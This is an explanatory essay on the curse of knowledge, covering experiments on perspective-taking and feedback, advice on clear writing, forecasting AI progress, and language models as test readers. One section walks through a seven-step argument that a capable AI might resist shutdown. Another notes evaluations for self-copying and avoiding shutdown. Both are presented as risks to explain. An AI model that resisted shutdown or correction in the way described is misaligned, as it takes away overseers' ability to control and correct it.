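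They also cite an earlier study in which people wore an embarrassing T-shirt and estimated how many others in the room could identify the celebrity on it. Seventy-three per cent of the wearers said they had considered another number first, and 72 per cent of those had started with a higher one. If this account is right, people who try harder should do better, provided they keep going past the first plausible guess.

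### Warnings and rewards

Telling people about the bias, the easiest remedy, doesn't seem to work. Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell reported this for hindsight bias in a 1996 paper titled *No reduction in hindsight bias after complete information and repeated testing*. *What have I just done?* reviews research on anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, and reports that this pull also appears to persist despite warnings and rewards for accuracy.

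A warning may do more for nervous speakers. PsyBlog's *The Illusion of Transparency* describes a study by Savitsky and Gilovich (2003) in which speakers gave better speeches after learning that they looked less nervous than they felt. The warning may have worked by calming the speakers, and the result is not evidence that they became better at judging what an audience understood.

The bias persisted when people were paid for accuracy in 1989 and in the 2006 experiments, but Epley and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy reduced it. These results are compatible, because a reward can reduce a bias without removing it. Effort also helps more when people know which way to correct. Anyone who knows that Tom is being sarcastic can work out that Steve will find the message less clear, so further thought moves the estimate in the right direction. Someone adjusting an arbitrary number supplied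 by an experimenter often doesn't know whether to go up or down.

Extra motivation can even backfire when the aim is to keep something secret. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which speakers identified a shape for a partner who couldn't see one of the other shapes. If the hidden shape was a large square, speakers tended to call the visible one "the small square", revealing that there was a larger one. Speakers with a reason to keep the hidden shape secret did this more often, perhaps because trying to hide it kept it on their minds.

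### Thinking about the other person

Teachers of writing often advise their students to keep the reader in mind. In experiments, the closest equivalents of this advice have mostly not helped. In one of the 2018 experiments, 90 pairs of students played a version of the shapes game. Before each description, a third of the speakers had to answer "Which three figures are visible to your addressee?" They still referred to information that their partners did not have. Speakers who reported thinking about their partner's view gave away less of this information, but that is only a correlation, and careful speakers may do both.

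Two years later, much the same team tried this remedy on the voicemail stories in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2020). The bias that Epley and colleagues had found appeared again, and directing readers' attention to the friend's point of view did not reduce it. Readers first had to state what the friend knew about Tom's experience, and the experimenters corrected anyone who got this wrong. The readers therefore knew the friend was uninformed, but they still expected the friend to notice the sarcasm.

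One kind of instruction did work. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, used a task in which the listener knows more than the speaker. A "director" asks the participant to move objects on a set of shelves that stands between them. The participant can see every object, but some compartments are closed on the director's side. If she asks for "the short torch" and the shortest torch is in one of those compartments, she must mean the shortest one she can see.

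All 68 participants in the first experiment learned that the director couldn't see into the closed compartments or ask for anything in them. Half were only told to consider her perspective, and they chose the hidden object 56 per cent of the time. The other half heard one worked example, which explained that she couldn't mean one torch and so must mean the other. They chose the hidden object 5 per cent of the time.

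A second experiment with 100 people split the example into its two parts. The error rate was 38 per cent with neither part and 9 per cent with both. It was 13 per cent for people who heard only which torch the director must mean, and 21 per cent for people who heard only which torch she couldn't mean. Wang and colleagues conclude that people need help using the other person's view, and that telling them to set aside their own has no significant effect. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. A fall from 38 to 21 per cent would be useful if it were real, and groups of about 25 people are too small to rule it out.

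The participants knew what the director could see, but most of their errors came from failing to work out what this implied about her words. Readers of the voicemail stories had the same trouble. They could say what the friend knew, but they didn't work out how the message would sound to someone who knew only that. Still, the successful example was almost identical to the test questions, so participants may have learned a rule that works only in that game. Writers rarely get an example that similar to what they have to write next.

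### Why feedback worked in 2021 and not in 1989

In the 1989 experiment, telling students the right answer after each guess made no detectable difference. Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues had more success with the voicemail stories in *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021). Their 142 students rated how a friend would take each message, from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic), then read a short text and rated the same message again.

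Some students read how accurate their rating was, on a scale from "completely right" to "completely wrong". Others read how the story continued. For example, after Tom's message about a dull dance class, his friend Eileen went to look for her dancing shoes because she could hardly wait to join him. A control group read an irrelevant text. The table gives the second ratings.

| Text between the two ratings | Tom disliked the event | Tom liked the event | Difference |
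|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 3.75 | 3.11 | 0.64 |
| How accurate the rating was | 1.79 | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| How the friend reacted | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.00 |

Seeing the friend's reaction removed the bias completely, and a second experiment with 90 new students, who rated each message only once, gave the same result. But these students had just read that Eileen believed Tom, so they could report her view without having to imagine it. What they had read did not clearly help them when they went on to the next story. Their first ratings of the sarcastic messages averaged 3.91, against 4.34 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

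The students who learned how accurate they were carried something over, since their first ratings averaged 2.68, but they may only have learned how to score well. The experimenters had decided that "definitely sincere" was the right answer for every message, so anyone who noticed this could give low ratings without thinking about the friend. The students' remaining bias of 0.42 suggests that many of them did something like this.

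Seen this way, the 1989 and 2021 results hardly conflict. The 1989 students learned the right answer for one company and then had to guess for another, with a different report and forecast. This could help them only if they drew a general lesson about their own bias. The 2021 students who saw the friend's reaction didn't draw such a lesson either, but did better because they had just read how the friend took the message they were rating.

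Feedback can have a more lasting effect when the audience stays the same. Damen and colleagues' 2018 paper cites work by Horton and Gerrig, in which speakers learned through repeated experience what a particular listener needed to hear. A teacher with the same class all year is in a similar position, unlike a textbook author, who may never meet a reader.

### How much bad writing the bias explains

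In *The Sense of Style* (2014), the psychologist Steven Pinker bases a theory of bad writing on these findings. He calls the curse of knowledge "the single best explanation of why good people write bad prose", in a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist. It doesn't occur to writers that readers may not know their jargon, can't fill in the steps that seem too obvious to mention, and can't picture the scene. Pinker's example is an eminent biologist who gave a general audience a lecture suited to molecular biologists. When the host interrupted to ask for a clearer explanation, the biologist seemed surprised and rather annoyed.

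The speaker's surprise is the most telling detail, because someone who used jargon to impress people would have known it was hard to follow. But unclear prose has many other causes. Some writers do want to impress. Others are writing for colleagues who understand the jargon, or have no time to revise. Cautious officials may prefer vague sentences because they are harder to prove wrong, and writers who don't fully understand a subject can't explain it clearly.

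These explanations predict different behavior. If the curse of knowledge is the cause, writers would be surprised when readers get lost and glad to fix the text, and they would write more clearly about subjects they have just learned. If writers are trying to impress, they would already know which passages are difficult and would resist simplifying them. None of the experiments described here compares these causes in real prose. The experiments make it very likely that the curse of knowledge causes some bad writing, but Pinker's claim that it is the best single explanation of bad writing is a judgment based on experience.

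His practical advice, such as spelling out abbreviations and replacing abstractions with concrete descriptions, can be useful even if that claim is too strong. None of these trials tested the advice on prose, but it resembles the instruction that worked for Wang and colleagues. "Does the reader know what these three letters stand for?" gives the writer a more specific question to answer than "think of the reader" does. But familiar terms don't look like jargon to people who use them every day. Searching a draft for every run of capital letters gets round this for abbreviations, though it won't find ordinary words that specialists use in a special sense.

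Pinker also recommends putting a draft aside and rereading it later. Temple Law School passes on similar advice from a trial lawyer, who suggests spending a weekend not thinking about the case. This is sensible because ambiguity is easier to see once the writer has forgotten what a sentence was supposed to mean. But a weekend is not long enough to forget professional knowledge. After a weekend away, a chemist may notice a missing step in the argument but will still read "reduction" as a gain of electrons. None of these trials tested a delay, so this advice rests on plausibility alone.

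The recommendation to show drafts to real readers has the best support. It is the practical equivalent of reading about Eileen's dancing shoes. The writer doesn't have to become less biased, because the reader supplies the view that the writer can't reconstruct. The 2021 results indicate that feedback on one draft may do little for the next, so the writer needs readers each time.

How the writer asks also matters, because a reader who has misunderstood a passage, like Steve with his voicemail, may sincerely report that it was clear. Temple Law School suggests having test listeners tell the story back, or asking them questions they can answer only if they followed it. Test readers should also know as little as the intended audience, which usually rules out colleagues. Each reader can come to the text fresh only once, because anyone who has had a confusing paragraph explained now knows what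 it was meant to say. This makes good test readers scarce, which is one reason some writers use AI models as test readers.

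## Explaining AI risk, judging forecasts and using AI models as test readers

In most of the experiments described so far, the other person lacked a single fact, such as whether Tom enjoyed the show. Arguments about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, are harder for a newcomer to follow because they have many steps and each one may be unfamiliar. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate inferential distance, the number of steps of background and argument between what a listener already accepts and the speaker's claim. He says they therefore go back one step in an explanation when they need to go back two or more.

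One of his examples is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, because physicists have learned from the history of their field to value simple theories. Someone without that background finds the remark only mildly interesting and wonders why the biologist relies on it so heavily. The biologist decides that anyone who still disagrees must be an idiot.

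Yudkowsky traces the error to human evolution. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing. Someone who discovered an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but everybody already knew what an oasis was and why water mattered. People therefore came to expect one step of explanation to be enough, and to treat anyone whose claim lacked obvious support as a liar or a fool.

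The essay offers no test of this story, and a good one is hard to think of. Those bands also included children, who lacked much of the adults' background knowledge, so adults must often have had to explain more than one step. The bias also doesn't need a special evolutionary origin. If people start from their own view and correct too little, as Nickerson and Epley's team proposed, they will underestimate long distances anyway. And listeners who reject an unsupported claim may just be sensible, since they can't tell an expert from a crank without seeing the steps.

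Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Illusion of Transparency*, has more evidence behind it because it draws on experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues. In one, some people learned that the obsolete idiom "the goose hangs high" meant the future looked good, and others learned that it meant the future looked gloomy. Each group expected uninformed listeners to guess the meaning it had learned.

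In another experiment, speakers read out ambiguous sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", trying to convey the meaning shown in a picture. They thought listeners had understood 72 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 61. A speaker who assumed that everyone understood would have said 100, so w was about 0.28. People who overheard the sentences expected listeners to understand only 56 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky does not mention in his summary whether these people knew the intended meaning. If they did, knowing it was not enough to cause the error, and the act of speaking must have contributed.

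None of these experiments involved a chain of steps, but a rough calculation shows why small errors could matter more in a long argument. If a listener has an independent 80 per cent chance of following each of seven steps, they have a 21 per cent chance of following the whole argument. A speaker who overestimates each chance by ten points, about the size of the error in Tullis and Feder's trivia experiments, would put it at 48 per cent. In practice, people who follow one step are more likely to follow the next, so the real gap is smaller.

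### The steps behind one claim

Discussions of AI risk often include the claim that a capable AI might resist being shut down, which can sound like science fiction to a newcomer. The table gives one version of the background to this claim, along with terms a specialist might use without explaining them.

| | What a newcomer needs to know | Specialist's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers don't write an AI model's behaviour rule by rule. An automatic process adjusts the model until its outputs score well. | training, reward |
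| 2 | Some AI systems do more than answer questions. They carry out long tasks and choose each action in the light of earlier results. | agent |
| 3 | A system can pursue a result without having feelings. "Goal" here means that it keeps trying other routes when one fails. | goal, objective |
| 4 | The goal may differ from the one the developers wanted, because several different goals could have scored equally well in training. | misalignment |
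| 5 | A system can't finish its task once someone switches it off, so staying on helps with almost any goal. | instrumental convergence |
| 6 | A capable system could work out that people might switch it off, and find a way to prevent it. | situational awareness |
| 7 | Developers can train a system to accept shutdown, but they can't be sure that the training will hold in new situations. | corrigibility, generalization |

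Someone who has not heard step 5 may ask why a machine would be afraid of dying, and someone who has not heard step 7 may ask why nobody simply tells it to obey. Both are good questions, and a specialist who thinks they are stupid is making the same mistake as the biologist.

The familiar words in the right-hand column may confuse newcomers the most, because newcomers won't think to look them up. "Reward" suggests a treat the system enjoys, and "goal" suggests a conscious wish.

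Yudkowsky advises speakers to start from what the audience already accepts and to sound no more certain than the steps so far justify. He also warns them not to hint that the audience is a dozen steps behind, because that would sound condescending. The number of steps is partly arbitrary, since an engineer might need only three of these seven and a philosopher might split step 3 into several. A reader can also understand all seven but reject the fourth or the last.

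### How much of the disagreement is misunderstanding

If poor explanation caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, people who studied each other's arguments at length should come to agree more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which 22 people tried this. They disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The eleven concerned participants were specialists in the subject. Nine of the eleven sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

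The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

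The groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance. But the groups disagreed sharply about timing, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps.

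That last difference alone could produce a large gap. The percentages in the seven-step argument can also stand for how likely a person thinks each step is to be true, given the ones before it. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent then gives the whole argument 21 per cent, while someone who gives every step 40 per cent gives it 0.16 per cent. The two could understand each other perfectly and still differ more than a hundredfold. The participants did not necessarily reason this way. The concerned group also relied on an analogy with other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

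The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. One of the project's best questions was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, averaged over both possible outcomes.

This is good evidence that misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement between well-informed people, but poor evidence about everyone else, such as a voter or minister who has heard only the conclusion. The organizers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and people whose doubts rested on a simple misunderstanding may have changed their minds long before. An experiment could measure how much explanation matters for less informed people by giving some the bare claim and others every step of the argument,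 then testing understanding and agreement separately. If understanding rose but agreement did not, poor explanation was not the reason they disagreed.

Some sceptics object to the diagnosis. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes this dispute as a clash of worldviews, each with its own assumptions and vocabulary. Each view can seem almost self-evident to those who hold it.

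Scott Alexander, one of their critics, was surprised that they had said so little about AI systems that improve themselves. This was because they believe the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so better technical design would not remove them. A critic who mistook this for ignorance might explain self-improvement to them again, which would not help. They warn that anyone who reads a statement without its premises will think that "your opponent is clueless".

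The curse of knowledge could lead to this mistake. People who find a conclusion obvious tend to expect that anyone who has heard the reasons will find it obvious too, so they may take continued disagreement as proof that the other person hasn't understood. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that real misunderstanding is rare. They complain that readers took "normal" to mean mundane, and they suggest that people who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. A better way to check for misunderstanding than guessing from the disagreement is to ask each side to summarize the other's view and let the other side correct the summary.

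### Three ways to be wrong about a forecast

People sometimes suspect that experts forecast badly because they know too much. Whether the curse of knowledge could be the cause depends on what they are forecasting.

Forecasting AI progress does not require judging what a less-informed person thinks, so the curse of knowledge does not directly affect it. Extra knowledge should help, and recently it has. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

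Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Todd says that it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last and that he misjudged how benchmark scores grow, neither of which is an error about other people's minds.

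The ranking of the groups needs some caution because Todd's forecasts cover a single period in which AI advanced unusually fast. Whoever expected the most progress was likely to score well on many questions at once, and an unexpected slowdown might have reversed the order. However, You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* mentions a similar miss in an earlier contest, where superforecasters gave only a 9.7 per cent chance to AI benchmark results that were later achieved.

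The bias can distort forecasts of what less-informed people will believe or do, such as how quickly firms will adopt a tool or whether voters will support a law. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, for example, reason at length before answering. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after they came out. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching between models automatically. People who relied on those models every day could easily have overestimated how many others did, though this example doesn't include their estimates.

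Forecasts of AI risk also involve this kind of prediction, because the danger depends partly on how society responds. An expert under the curse of knowledge would expect other people to notice the danger sooner than they will, and so would underestimate the risk. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates after GPT-4 seem to have made the opposite mistake, since the public and policymakers reacted more than these participants had expected. Three people are too few to show a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that the bias dominates.

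Hindsight bias affects how people judge an old forecast once they know the result. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus's doubts were ordinary at the time, though they look foolish now. The researchers surveyed seven months earlier had put such a result almost thirty years away. To judge his doubts fairly, we have to ask what the evidence supported in July 2025.

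Writing forecasts down as numbers prevents people from misremembering them, although the outcome can still seem more obvious than it was. Vaguer predictions are more open to hindsight bias. Todd already knew how things had turned out when he also scored several informal statements from March 2025, judging about three to be on track and three or four too slow.

### Whether an AI model can read like a beginner

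A writer who runs out of fresh readers can ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read a draft as a beginner would. To do this, the model has to set aside far more knowledge than any human expert has.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill by having more than 20 models estimate the difficulty of questions from four sets of exam material, including the US medical licensing exam and the SAT, a college admission test. The models' difficulty rankings had an average correlation of only 0.28 with rankings based on real students' results. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models also tended to underestimate the difficulty, so both their resolution and their calibration were poor. When the experimenters told models to answer the questions as a weak student would, the models' scores typically changed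 by less than one percentage point.

Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, but the name fits the failed role-play better than the difficulty estimates. If knowing too much had made the estimates worse, the least capable models should have made the best ones, but theirs were among the worst. The correlation for Llama2-7B, a small and old model, was 0.04. Every model also saw the correct answer before estimating, and there was no comparison group that estimated without it.

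Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, also found that models were poor at estimating difficulty directly. They got much better results by having models play a classroom of pupils with different abilities answering mathematics questions, then calculating the difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. These estimates correlated with data from real American pupils at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

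In this experiment, models weaker at mathematics predicted difficulty better than stronger ones, as the curse of knowledge would suggest. Some of a weaker model's mistakes may be real rather than simulated. The three correlations are the best from many set-ups, so a teacher who tried one set-up on new questions should expect a lower correlation. The correlations also measure resolution, not calibration, so a simulated class could still greatly overestimate how many pupils can answer each question.

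Models can look much better on tests designed for people. For a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave models the violin task, and GPT-5 showed no bias. People showed a difference of only four or five points in the large replications, so GPT-5 did only slightly better. The task has also been in print since 2007, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data.

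Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, set a harder test, with 480 scenes in which a model speaks as a character. In one, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know Spanish. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model has read the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks, and should answer as someone who did not understand. Each scene was paired with another that had a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang took how often replies used their own scene's fact and subtracted how often they used the paired scene's fact. A score of 100 would mean that every reply gave the secret away.

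Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 67 for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 for speech the character could not hear. When Zhang asked them separately what the character could hear and understand, most answered correctly. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand the speech but still mentioned its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

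People who read the voicemail stories made a similar mistake when they correctly stated what Tom's friend knew but then failed to use it. The models' mistake may have a different cause. Fiction often tells readers things that the characters miss, and the models may have been following this convention, since they revealed almost as much when Zhang asked them to write the character's line in the role of the scene's author.

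Five of the six proprietary models, which companies offer only as a service, did far better, scoring 9 or less in every main condition. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 when it had only the list of languages, but 3 when it spent more effort on reasoning. A different layout and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for unheard speech from 0 to 21, so a model that passes in one format may fail in another.

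Asking models to list what the character could perceive, and then answer, cut the leaks by about 65 per cent on average, but some models included the secret in the list. When Zhang withheld the secret and gave the open-weight models only what the character could observe, their average leak score across four kinds of hidden information fell from 61 to zero, and they still used the facts the character was allowed to know.

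A writer can do something similar by giving a model the draft in a new conversation, without the outline, the notes or any discussion of what the draft is supposed to mean. If the model restates the argument wrongly, the writer has probably left something out. This works for knowledge that only the writer has, like the location of Yudkowsky's oasis. But the writer can't withhold what the model learned in training, such as what specialists mean by "reward". The model could probably follow the shutdown argument with four of its seven steps missing, so the writer still needs to test the draft on a beginner.
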